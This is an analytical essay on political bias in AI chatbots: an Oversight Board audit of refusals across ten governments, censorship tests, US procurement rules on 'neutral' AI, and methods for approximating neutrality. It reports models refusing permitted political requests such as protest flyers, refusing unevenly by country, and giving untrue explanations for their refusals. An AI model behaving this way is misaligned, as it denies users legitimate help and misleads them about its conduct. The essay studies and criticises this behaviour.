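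The usual reply, that a bad motive doesn't make a good rule worse, is fair. A restaurant whose cooks wash their hands only because they fear the health inspector still serves safer food. But motive also helps predict where the rules will be. A company that fears scandal will work hardest to prevent answers that can end up in a screenshot, such as a slur or an endorsement of a candidate. It has less reason to look for a slight bias across thousands of ordinary answers, which no single user would notice. It may also loosen or tighten its rules when the government changes, even if the risk to voters stays the same.

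The persuasion experiments also complicate the developers' defence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if rival campaigns had equal access to the best models, the companies supplying them could favour one side by deciding which positions the models will argue for. Every restriction on persuasion is a decision of this kind. If a chatbot can out-argue a world-champion debater, a campaign that can't use one is at a real disadvantage against a rival that can, so the evidence that makes restrictions look necessary also makes applying them unevenly look more harmful.

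## Do the restrictions bring a bias of their own?

A model can refuse some requests more than others even when the company's rule covers every side equally. The clearest evidence of this concerns national governments rather than American parties. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compares how readily ten models criticise rulers who punish criticism and rulers who don't. Meta created and funds the Board, which makes binding decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had no role in the study, which included one of Meta's models.

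### Flyers and limericks about ten governments

Five of the countries in the study (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or hardly enforce them. In March 2026 the researchers sent seven kinds of request to models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two asked for critical material, namely a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, for example on whether the user should support the government. The last two asked for an argument that violence against the authorities is justified, and for a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

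Each request had one of four possible targets in each country: an office such as the presidency, a named leader, an institution or ruling party, or the government as a whole. The researchers sent every version five times, which makes 7 × 4 × 10 × 10 × 5 = 14,000 requests. Technical failures removed 476, leaving 13,524 responses. All requests were in English and came from Australia. The researchers switched off the hosting companies' extra safety filters, so the refusals came from the models themselves.

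A classifier sorted the responses into refusals and compliance, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a sample of 390. Evasive responses, such as a "critical" flyer that praised its target, counted as refusals.

On average, the models refused 14% of requests for critical flyers and limericks about the permissive countries and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. For China the figure was 45%, according to Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*. The Oversight Board also gives an odds ratio:

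odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)]

Here p is the chance of a refusal for a restrictive country and q the chance for a permissive one. The raw averages give an odds ratio of (0.34 / 0.66) / (0.14 / 0.86), or about 3.2. The published figure is higher, at 8.63, because the researchers' statistical model allows for differences between AI models, while the raw averages include some that never refused. The 95% confidence interval, from 2.75 to 27.1, is wide largely because there were only ten countries, but even its lower end is well above 1, which would mean no difference.

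### Refusing often and refusing unevenly

The averages hide large differences between models. The table shows refusals of critical flyers and limericks for eight of the ten. The gap is the restrictive figure minus the permissive one, in percentage points. (The study's "Claude Sonnet 4" was in fact Sonnet 4.5, and its "Claude Opus 4" was Opus 4.1.)

| Model | Permissive countries | Restrictive countries | Average of the two | Gap |
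|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% | 37.5% | 43 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% | 15% | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% | 15.5% | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% | 21% | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% | 17% | 26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% | 23.5% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Refusals make a model less useful to everybody, and uneven refusals also put particular political causes at a disadvantage. GPT-5.2 refused more often overall than Gemini 3 Pro, but it was about equally likely to write a flyer whichever group of countries the target belonged to. Gemini 3 Pro wrote nearly all the flyers requested about the permissive countries and refused almost a third of the requests about the restrictive ones. Comparing only the overall refusal rates would correctly show that Gemini 3 Pro was less restrictive, but would miss that it was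 also much less even-handed.

A model that refuses all requests or none of them necessarily has the same refusal rate for every group of countries. GPT-5.2's result is therefore more informative than Grok's, because it shows that a model can refuse a fair number of political requests without singling out one group.

Gemini 3 Pro is also the more capable and expensive of the two Google models, but it applied its restrictions less evenly than Flash. The two share a developer and a generation, so this is a fairly direct counterexample to the idea that a better model will apply its restrictions more fairly. It is only one pair, though, and Flash was less restrictive in other ways too. Flash refused 72% of the requests about violence, compared with 96% for Pro, so it may have been more even because it has fewer restrictions rather than because its restrictions are fairer.

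### Taiwan, and a rule about world leaders

Legal restrictions only roughly predict what the models refused. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, rates Taiwan as free, yet Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten countries, above one of the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with an average of 7.5% for the other four permissive countries. The corresponding figures for Claude Opus 4.1 were 82.5% and 47.5%.

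Several other rows in the published comparison seem to be labelled with the wrong model's name. One gives Gemini 3 Flash a refusal rate of 25% for Taiwan, although the Oversight Board says elsewhere that Gemini never refused such requests. Judging by the overall averages, that row belongs to DeepSeek-V3. If so, a Chinese model had the largest gaps for Taiwan after Claude's.

Taiwan's own laws can't explain any of this. Perhaps the models treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject because they associate it with its dispute with China. The results for Turkey don't follow Turkish law closely either, since Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer the researchers requested about President Erdoğan.

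The reasons models gave for refusing were often untrue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests for a flyer about Erdoğan and once said its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. It refused all five about each of Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the king of Thailand. Gemini 3 Pro refused a flyer about Xi, saying it didn't produce content attacking specific world leaders, though it too had written every flyer about Trump.

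This is arguably worse than a refusal with no explanation. A user who is told that the rule covers all leaders will probably assume that people on the other side get the same answer, and has no reason to check. The explanation may not be deliberate concealment, since models don't reliably report the causes of their own behaviour, but it still misinforms the user.

### Opinions and violence

The models declined 41% of requests for opinions about permissive countries and the same share for restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4 Fast and both DeepSeek models almost always answered, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash declined most often, regardless of the government.

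Gemini 3 Flash mostly avoided giving its own opinions but wrote every critical flyer and limerick. This is encouraging for people who want chatbots to keep out of politics, because a developer can evidently stop a chatbot from taking sides without stopping it from helping users who do.

The requests about violence showed no overall gap either, with refusal rates of 94% for permissive countries and 92% for restrictive ones. A large overall gap was unlikely because the models refused nearly all of these requests. Grok 4 Fast was an exception, refusing 89% of them for restrictive countries and only 61% for permissive ones.

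When models did give opinions, they were less likely to say that users should support the restrictive governments, but more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against them. A few models that often gave opinions account for most of this. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3's opinions about China were favourable to the authorities. For DeepSeek-R1, the share was 84% for China and 2% for Turkey.

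### What might have caused the gap

The study measures only what the models wrote, so it can't show whether the unevenness came from the training text, post-training or a deliberate policy. The restrictive countries also differ from the permissive ones in many ways besides their laws. Writing as a member of the Board in *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor says that inadequate checking by the companies could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship.

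The training text is one possible source of bias. Osmonbekov's *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that directly tested the influence of Chinese state media. The researchers took Meta's Llama 2 13B, whose training data had included little or no such material, and trained it further on 6,400 state-scripted news examples. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. According to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), the researchers found no evidence that governments had intentionally tried to influence chatbots.

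The refusals more likely arise because such models learned to treat criticism of certain rulers as dangerous or illegal. They could have picked that up from ordinary news reports about people imprisoned for such criticism, and cautious post-training could then have led the models to refuse. A favourable view of a government doesn't explain the refusals very well, because Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer about Xi even though it never recommended supporting any of the restrictive governments and usually cited human rights in its reasoning.

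Government pressure is another possible source of bias, but there is almost no public information about it. *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (Asare-Kyei, 2026) describes freedom of information requests that the Board sent to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The Board asked whether the agencies had contacted AI companies to obtain users' prompts or change what models say. Fifteen agencies replied, and none supplied the information. Most said they had no such records or no relevant policy, while London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny holding any records.

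The blank result is weak evidence either way on whether, for instance, Saudi or Thai officials have approached an AI company, because the Board did not ask any of the five restrictive countries. The companies have not provided this information either. Meta declined to comment on the study to *Fortune*, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not reply, according to Osmonbekov.

The study has other limits. Most of the models it tested were several months old at the time, and all three American market leaders have since released newer ones. It used only two prompts for critical material, in one language, and reached the models through programming interfaces rather than the chatbots most people use. The researchers also told the models to follow the user's instructions exactly. Ordinary users don't do this, and it may have reduced refusals.

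A more basic gap is that the study included no requests for flyers praising the same rulers. A model that refuses to write either for or against Xi treats his supporters and critics alike, even if it treats Trump's critics better. A model that writes only the flyer praising Xi is much worse. The study's results don't distinguish between these two cases.

### Would a flyer put anyone in danger?

The best defence of uneven refusals is that the same request can be more dangerous in one country than in another. A flyer mocking the king is harmless in London but could send somebody to prison in Bangkok, so a cautious model might refuse to write the Thai flyer without being biased towards the Thai monarchy. The models' reasoning gives this some support. Of the 232 responses saying that there was no good reason to protest against a restrictive government, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% of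 the 145 such responses about permissive governments. Most models also refused the flyer more often than the limerick, as one would expect if they were reacting to the dangers of a street protest.

Most of the danger is removed when the request comes from abroad. The Oversight Board imagines people in Brisbane who want a flyer for a protest against events in China or Saudi Arabia. The flyer would be legal in Australia, and refusing to write it would extend a foreign government's speech laws to a country that has rejected them. Some risk could remain, such as to a protester's relatives in China, but the protester will have far more information about that than the model has.

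However, the experiment only partly matches the Brisbane case. The flyer request began "There is a protest in" and then named the country whose rulers the flyer would criticise, so a model could reasonably infer that the protest was in Bangkok. The prompt didn't mention Australia, and a model used through a programming interface doesn't normally receive information about where a request comes from. The refusals show that models treat conditions in a restrictive country as a reason to decline, but not that the same models would refuse someone who said the protest was in Brisbane. Adding a sentence to the prompt that places the protest there would test this.

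Refusing to write the flyer is a poor way to protect even a protester in Bangkok. The model could write it and add a warning about the law, which would help people who didn't know the risk and leave the decision to those who did. A developer may reasonably not want any part in a user's arrest, though that worry is partly about the company. Danger also doesn't justify refusing in Taiwan, where a flyer against the president is legal. And if danger is the real reason for refusing, the model's response should include that reason instead of citing a rule about all world leaders.

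### Telling a safety refusal from censorship

A refusal justified by danger looks the same whether it prevents harm or suppresses a political view. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) defines censorship as refusal because the subject is politically sensitive. The definition excludes subtler forms, such as selective omission, because they involve no refusal.

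Their test removes the possibly harmful part of a request and keeps its political topic, so if a model still refuses, it is hard to see what harm it could be preventing. They started with 3,600 sensitive prompts, half based on tweets that X had removed or withheld and half adapted from prompts about subjects censored in China. GPT-4o extracted the topic of each prompt, and the researchers then asked each model only whether it could answer questions about that topic. For example, a request to explain how to undermine the "One China" principle in international forums became a question about diplomatic strategies for Taiwan's recognition.

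The share of refusals that disappear is:

S = 1 − R_c / R_r

R_r is the refusal rate for the full requests, and R_c is the rate for the topics alone. A high S means that most refusals depended on what the user wanted done, not just on the subject.

| Model | Full request refused | Bare topic refused | Refusals that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% | 97% |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% | 90% |
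| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% | 81% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 (70B version) | 25.8% | 11.8% | 54% |

Yadav and colleagues say that most of DeepSeek R1's refusals were associated with censorship, but by their own measure slightly fewer than half remained after the change. They say the same of Llama 3.1 8B, whose censorship rate was 26.7%. That figure is unreliable, because 87% of the model's replies to the bare topics were irrelevant or nonsensical and they calculated the rate from the rest. These models are old and mostly small, so the method matters more now than the scores. The number of parameters had no clear effect on how often a model refused, which Yadav and colleagues attribute to differences in developers' safety training.

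The test catches only the crudest censorship. A model that discusses Thai politics in general but refuses to write anything against the king would pass. The Board's method covers that case by holding the request constant and changing the country, but it can't rule out that the request is really more dangerous for one country than for another. Because the two tests have opposite weaknesses, a refusal that fails both is much harder to defend as a safety measure. Yadav and colleagues also give one example of changing the country, in which Qwen 2.5 refused the request about undermining the "One China" principle but helped with a matching one about how France could challenge the authority of the European Union.

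Another way to make the request harmless is to ask a model to repeat text that is already public. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) did this every two weeks with Wikipedia articles on 421 social topics. Refusals were rare, between 1.2% and 3.9% depending on the model, and GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic.

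But refusals on some topics changed without any announcement. GPT-4.1's refusals of material about Israel rose substantially in August 2025. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing material on medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing people to sue anyone who sends abortion pills by post. The timing does not establish the cause, and Dai and colleagues recommend further investigation. These changes show that a one-off audit, including the Board's, can go out of date without notice from the developer.

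### Refusals that depend on who is asking

Refusals can also vary with the user instead of the target. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), Li, Chen and Saphra gave GPT-3.5 invented biographies of the person making a request. The model was more likely to refuse censored or illegal information to users presented as young, female or Asian American. It also tended to refuse to argue for political positions that the user would probably dislike. Even support for a particular American football team changed how often it refused, apparently because the model inferred the fan's politics.

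GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and its refusal rates are not evidence about current models. The experiment's design is still useful because it tests whether refusals meet the standard of uniform neutrality, which is that a model should answer about the same way whatever information it has about the user. It also shows a weakness in audits that send every request from an anonymous account. A chatbot that stores past conversations has much more information about its users than a one-paragraph biography provides, so a model could pass an anonymous audit and still refuse a conservative's request for a liberal speech.

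### Why silence can favour the stronger side

Suppose a developer fixed all this, and its model refused to write political flyers for or against anyone. That would be equal treatment, but it could still favour the side that needs the help less, as a simple calculation shows. Let R be what the stronger side can produce by itself, r what the weaker side can produce, and H the amount that a chatbot would add for each. With the chatbot's help, the stronger side's advantage is:

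(R + H) / (r + H)

Without a chatbot's help, a group that produces R pieces of material has an advantage of R / r over one that produces r. When R is greater than r, this ratio is always larger than it would be if both groups got the same amount of help. If a ministry can put out 1,000 pieces a week and a group of dissidents 10, the ministry is ahead by 100 to 1. If a chatbot lets each of them produce 90 more, the ratio falls to 1,090 to 100, or about 11 to 1. Withdrawing that help from both restores the ministry's advantage to 100 to 1.

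The result depends on both sides gaining the same amount from the chatbot, but a ministry with hundreds of staff may gain far more than the dissidents do. If the chatbot multiplies everyone's output by ten, the ratio between the two sides' output stays at 100 to 1. If it helps large organisations more than small ones, refusing everybody would favour the weaker side. Refusal is most likely to help the powerful where they already have plenty of writers and their opponents have hardly any, as is the case with many of the governments in the Board's study. These governments have state broadcasters to praise them, while their critics may need outside help even to produce a decent flyer.

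Refusing to summarise information can work in a similar way. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) describes a case in which Microsoft's Copilot declined to summarise an article and a report about the Israeli military's use of AI in Gaza, citing "blocked content". ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all provided summaries. El Touny argues that such refusals are an exercise of power and that companies prefer them because saying nothing carries less legal and reputational risk. This is one user's experience with one chatbot, and it doesn't show that Copilot would have treated material favourable to Israel differently. But even refusals applied equally to both sides could favour a government or army, because it usually has a press office to summarise its case, while a reader who wants to understand the accusations against it may have only a long report and limited time.

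These restrictions matter less when people can use another model. El Touny got the summaries from three other chatbots, and a user who was refused a flyer by Gemini 3 Pro could have got it from Gemini 3 Flash. People who use a model inside another product often can't switch. A charity's writing tool or an employer's assistant may run on a model that somebody else picked, and its users may never learn which company's restrictions affected them.

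## Who decides what counts as neutral, and can neutrality be approximated?

The United States government can try to tell developers how their models should treat politics because it is a very large customer. Since July 2025, it has made political neutrality a condition for selling models to federal agencies. A charity usually can't do the same for the model inside its writing tool. Whoever sets the standard can change what a model tells its users, and a more capable model will only be better at meeting that standard, whatever it is.

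### What the American rules require

President Trump signed the order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. It requires agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, prioritising historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means models must not manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

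Under this exception, an official who asks for the best case against a gun law can get a one-sided speech. The exception also covers judgements that the user can easily see. The order requires the White House budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results, so developers could apparently keep a slant if they disclose it.

The rule for developers concerns neutrality of aim, because it forbids only what they do intentionally. Much of the measured political lean in chatbots appears to come from training text and ratings that nobody chose for political reasons. Even a large lean of that kind would not obviously break the rule.

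On December 11, 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline, the Office of Management and Budget issued its instructions to agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), also known as M-26-04. The memo repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. Every vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and what its risks are, user guides, and a way to send feedback. For some uses, such as a chatbot that serves the public, an agency may also ask for system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and bias test results.

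A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract, and the order then requires it to pay for removing the model. The memorandum exempts national security systems but encourages compliance. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

### What has happened since

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, spent most of 2026 turning the principles into a contract clause. Its March draft was much stricter than the budget office's memorandum. Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) notes that the draft again listed DEI as an ideological dogma. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government*, the draft would also have barred contractors from refusing a request because of their own discretionary policies. For government users, that could have overridden many restrictions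 that developers defend as safety measures.

The GSA withdrew most of this after two rounds of public comment. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause drops the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" and instead requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". It may now also suspend a model at any time, while the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had fixed the problem. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

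By contrast, in a memo issued a day later, on October 20, the Pentagon called compliance with the White House directives mandatory and gave purchasing staff template language for enforcing the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Staff may adapt the templates to each purchase, so a company that sells the same model to several agencies may have to meet somewhat different definitions of neutrality.

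### Should a government define neutrality?

The best argument for such rules is that they apply to the government's own tools. Philosophers developed the idea of liberal neutrality for states, and it is easier to defend for a chatbot that answers citizens on behalf of a federal agency than for one that a private company sells to willing customers. The order also states that it isn't meant to regulate the private market broadly. Some of its complaints concern plain errors, such as an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, and a government can ask for accurate pictures of its founders without taking a political side.

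Critics object that whoever defines neutrality can tilt it, and the order gives them good evidence. The only dogma it names, DEI, is one that the president's opponents tend to favour. At the signing, Trump said that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order's account of DEI includes conduct that most people would condemn in a model, such as suppressing facts, but also concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers disagree about how much these concepts explain, and a model can't report that disagreement without using the concepts. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* describes a similar tension between the March draft's ban on bias and its demand for truthful answers.

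A simple check is to swap the sides, as researchers do with pairs of countries or requests. If a Democratic president banned "ideological dogmas such as Christian nationalism", few Republicans would accept the rule as neutral, even if the rest of the text were identical. By that standard, the order is not even-handed. The budget office's wording is more even-handed, but the order it implements still contains the example.

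Vague wording also gives officials a lot of discretion. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* asks what being free of ideological dogmas means in practice. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and its coalition partners warned that the June draft was technically infeasible and open to political misuse. The final version of the clause drew milder criticism. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said that testing for bias is reasonable but that "ideological content" means different things to different people. An official could use the phrase to reject a vendor over content the administration dislikes. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause left less room for this, though still some.

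Hickok (2026) makes almost the opposite complaint, that the budget office's memorandum lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to only weak scrutiny. Both criticisms can be right. If the standard is vague and nobody independent does the testing, officials can overlook a slant they like and punish one they don't. A published test with a pass mark would reduce both problems. However, the order discourages detailed requirements, and there is a reason to avoid them, because a fixed test would give one administration's idea of balance more lasting force.

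### Did companies follow Washington?

OpenAI and Anthropic both published their tests for political bias in the autumn of 2025, between the order and the memorandum. The Office of Management and Budget then gave pairs of political prompts, the method Anthropic had used, as an example of an acceptable bias test. This timing gives some support to The Decoder's charge that Anthropic was following American politics, because it shows that both companies had a commercial reason to publicise this work. It doesn't show that either company changed a particular answer to please the government.

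*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that technology companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also raised major objections to the June draft, including to its "unbiased AI principles". Palantir wanted the GSA to withdraw the rule. Most of the disputed language then disappeared, so the companies and the government influenced each other.

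The charge that companies follow one country's politics is more serious for people outside the United States. Under the memorandum, an agency may ask whether a vendor trained its model abroad or changed it to comply with a foreign government's regulations, but the memorandum doesn't entitle a user in Jakarta or Berlin to learn what the vendor changed to satisfy the US government. If the company writes a special system prompt for federal customers, the change need not affect anyone else, but if it retrains the model, everyone gets the US government's idea of balance, including people whose political disputes have nothing to do with DEI.

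### Eight approximations

Governments and companies could still do better than choosing a definition and calling it neutral. Fisher and colleagues, who think full neutrality is impossible, propose eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to a single answer, three to a system's behaviour across many answers, and one to all the models on the market. The researchers judge each approach by whether it is useful, safe and clear, treats viewpoints fairly, and leaves users in control. The last column of the table lists the qualities they think each approach lacks.

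| Approximation | Level | What happens | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Answer | The model declines | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | Answer | The model says something related but doesn't answer | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | Answer | The model presents every reasonable view | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | Answer | The model answers and labels its bias | Safety, fairness |
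| Uniform neutrality | System | Every user gets about the same answer | User control |
| Reflective neutrality | System | The model mirrors each user's politics | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | System | The developer publishes the model's biases | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Market | People choose among models with different biases | Safety, clarity |

Fisher and colleagues rate no approach as both safe and giving users control. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they help explain why sincere developers build different products. A company that worries most about harm will tend towards refusal, and one that worries most about paternalism will tend towards labels and personalisation.

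**At the level of the answer**, refusal is at least easy to recognise, but avoidance often isn't. An avoidant model asked what share of a budget should go to schools might reply that schools serve children aged 5 to 18. If it gives the current share instead, some readers will take that as an endorsement. Reasonable pluralism is the most informative option, but somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and weak claims can gain credibility from appearing beside strong ones. Labelling a biased answer doesn't remove the bias, and Fisher and colleagues cite research in which models influenced people who knew about the bias.

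**At the level of the system**, uniform neutrality looks best in the table because it gives up only one quality, but it is weaker than it looks, since a chatbot that leans left for everybody would qualify. Reflective neutrality directly contradicts uniform neutrality, so a developer can't offer both on the same question. Reflective neutrality also leaves each user hearing mostly agreement.

**At the level of the market**, the model for neutrality through diversity is a free press, in which biased newspapers collectively give readers a range of views. Fisher and colleagues write the condition as:

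Var({Mᵢ(x)}) > k

Here Mᵢ(x) is the answer of model i to question x, and k is the minimum amount of variation. But variation doesn't guarantee balance. On a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), models at −9, −5 and −1 vary as much as models at −4, 0 and +4, though none of the first group is on the right. A useful version would also need to specify which views must be present. Users would also need to know each model's bias and be free to switch.

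The choice among these approaches should depend on the question. Fisher and colleagues thought that questions about voting and universal human rights needed a direct answer, while contested questions of political opinion needed several viewpoints, and they tested whether models from 2024 and early 2025 responded this way. GPT-4o came closest, answering 88.6% of the voting questions directly and giving several viewpoints on 99.3% of the opinion questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more cautious and treated 68.8% of the questions about universal rights as matters for debate.

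GPT-4o also did the labelling, and human checkers agreed with it on only 75% of a sample. The more interesting problem is that the rights questions came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the researchers treated as settled. Most readers of this literature will share that defensible position, but it is still political, and some governments would dispute parts of the declaration. Someone therefore has to decide which questions are open before anyone can apply an approximation of neutrality.

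### Maximum equal approval

Stray proposes letting people on each side of a dispute judge the answers. Surveyors would show them an answer and ask whether it fairly represents their view alongside others, not whether they like it or agree with it. The best answer is the one with the highest approval that all sides can reach at the same time, which Stray calls maximum equal approval. He borrows the idea from Wikipedia, whose editors try to write articles in which all the major participants in a dispute recognise their own views.

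Suppose a chatbot has two possible answers on whether the United States should have stricter gun control. Surveyors show both to 1,000 supporters and 1,000 opponents:

| | Supporters who call it fair | Opponents who call it fair | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Answer B | 90% | 50% | 70% | 50% |

The two answers have the same average, so a developer who only counted satisfied people would see no difference between them. A developer following Stray's rule would choose A, because half of the opponents don't find their view in B, even though B pleases more supporters.

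The rule needs one clarification. Suppose there is also an answer C, which 85% of supporters and 75% of opponents call fair. If "equal" means exactly equal, A still wins, although both sides prefer C. It makes more sense to choose the answer whose lowest approval is highest:

best answer = the a that maximises min(p₁(a), p₂(a), …, pₙ(a))

Here pᵢ(a) is the share of group i that considers answer a to be fair. This rule picks C, which fits Stray's aim of the highest level of approval that every side can reach.

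Developers couldn't survey people about every answer, so they would collect many ratings and train a model to predict how each side would rate an answer. They already do something similar with raters in post-training, but here they would keep each side's ratings separate instead of merging them into one score.

**More than two sides.** The formula works for any number of groups, but adding a group can lower the best achievable score and never raise it. If Answer A satisfied only 30% of people who want to abolish private gun ownership, its score would fall from 70% to 30%. Stray thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups, so someone must leave the others out. He would include positions that many people hold or that have consequences for many people, but he admits that an adversary could make a fringe view look more popular than it is. A group could also manipulate the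 surveys by calling every answer unfair until one favoured it. Even without such tactics, Stray expects low scores on the most bitterly disputed topics, because partisans tend to see careful reporting as biased. He guesses that the best answer on Gaza might satisfy only 20% of each side.

Stray mentions research in which models gave different answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to, depending on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani. Maximum equal approval would give both groups the same answer and count them equally, regardless of their size. This is better than letting the language decide, but it depends on people being able to speak freely. In a country that imprisons critics of the king, a survey would measure fear as well as opinion, and the result could make official propaganda seem fair.

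**Settled facts.** The rule doesn't require answers to be true. Stray expects people who care about accuracy to reject sloppy answers, but they can only reject errors they notice. His preferred answer on Gaza got the legal status of "genocide" wrong, and both sides might have missed that. He would not have a chatbot hedge to everyone about whether the earth is flat, but he would include the best flat-earth arguments for a user who believes them, in the hope that the better case wins. Discarding inaccurate answers before any survey would be safer. That works for the shape of the earth, but less well where the sides disagree about which experts to believe, because someone must then choose the fact-checkers.

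The method would also miss any omission that all the surveyed groups share. American supporters and opponents of gun control could both approve of an answer that ignores how other countries regulate guns.

### Training for consistency

A developer that doesn't want to survey thousands of people can train a model to treat opposed subjects alike. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* tests how well such training works by making the same request about matched subjects, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to attack Christianity, it produced a long list of harms, but when they asked it to attack Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack and offered a qualified critique of particular practices.

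The researchers measure two things. Sentiment consistency is how evenly a model frames the two subjects, including its caveats and its standards of proof. Helpfulness consistency, despite the name, is an average of how helpful each answer is. A model can cheat on either measure alone. It can be perfectly even by hedging everything, or very helpful by writing slanted propaganda for whichever side the user names. For requests that test framing, the training therefore multiplies two rewards:

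reward = (reward for balance) × (reward for helpfulness)

A useless answer makes the second factor, and therefore the product, zero, however balanced its wording. Training also rewards helpfulness directly on a separate set of requests. About 1,000 training prompts were enough to substantially change Qwen3-14B, a small open model from Alibaba. The last column of the table shows results on the paired requests that Anthropic published.

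| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

A model with 14 billion parameters scored higher than far more capable ones. The first two columns exaggerate its lead, because its training used the same list of manipulation techniques as the test. The even-handedness column is a fairer comparison because other people wrote those requests. There, the model leads Gemini by seven points. GPT-5.5 judged all the answers for the two consistency measures, including its own, but the ranking stayed the same when other leading models judged them.

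Instructions alone helped less. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's public prompt on even-handedness, the models' answers became more balanced in framing but less helpful by about the same amount.

The method has limitations. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the examples that fix the balanced midpoint, so any slant in them becomes part of the definition of balance. The 50 pairs of subjects come from American and Western politics, and treating Islam as the left's counterpart to Christianity, for example, makes some sense in the United States but very little in Pakistan. The training also covers only single exchanges, so it might not prevent a model from becoming less helpful after a user reveals her politics in passing. Finally, two answers can be fully consistent with each other and still leave out the same thing.

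### Letting users choose a lean

Andrew Hall would rather let people pick a slant openly. In Free Systems' *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, he imagines a user who asks whether the state should restrict gender-affirming medical care for minors, gets a balanced summary, and then asks what she herself should think. A chatbot could infer her politics from past conversations and, without telling her, give her the answer she will like. Or it could let her choose between perspectives, such as an LGBTQ-rights one and a conservative one, so that she knows which slant she is getting.

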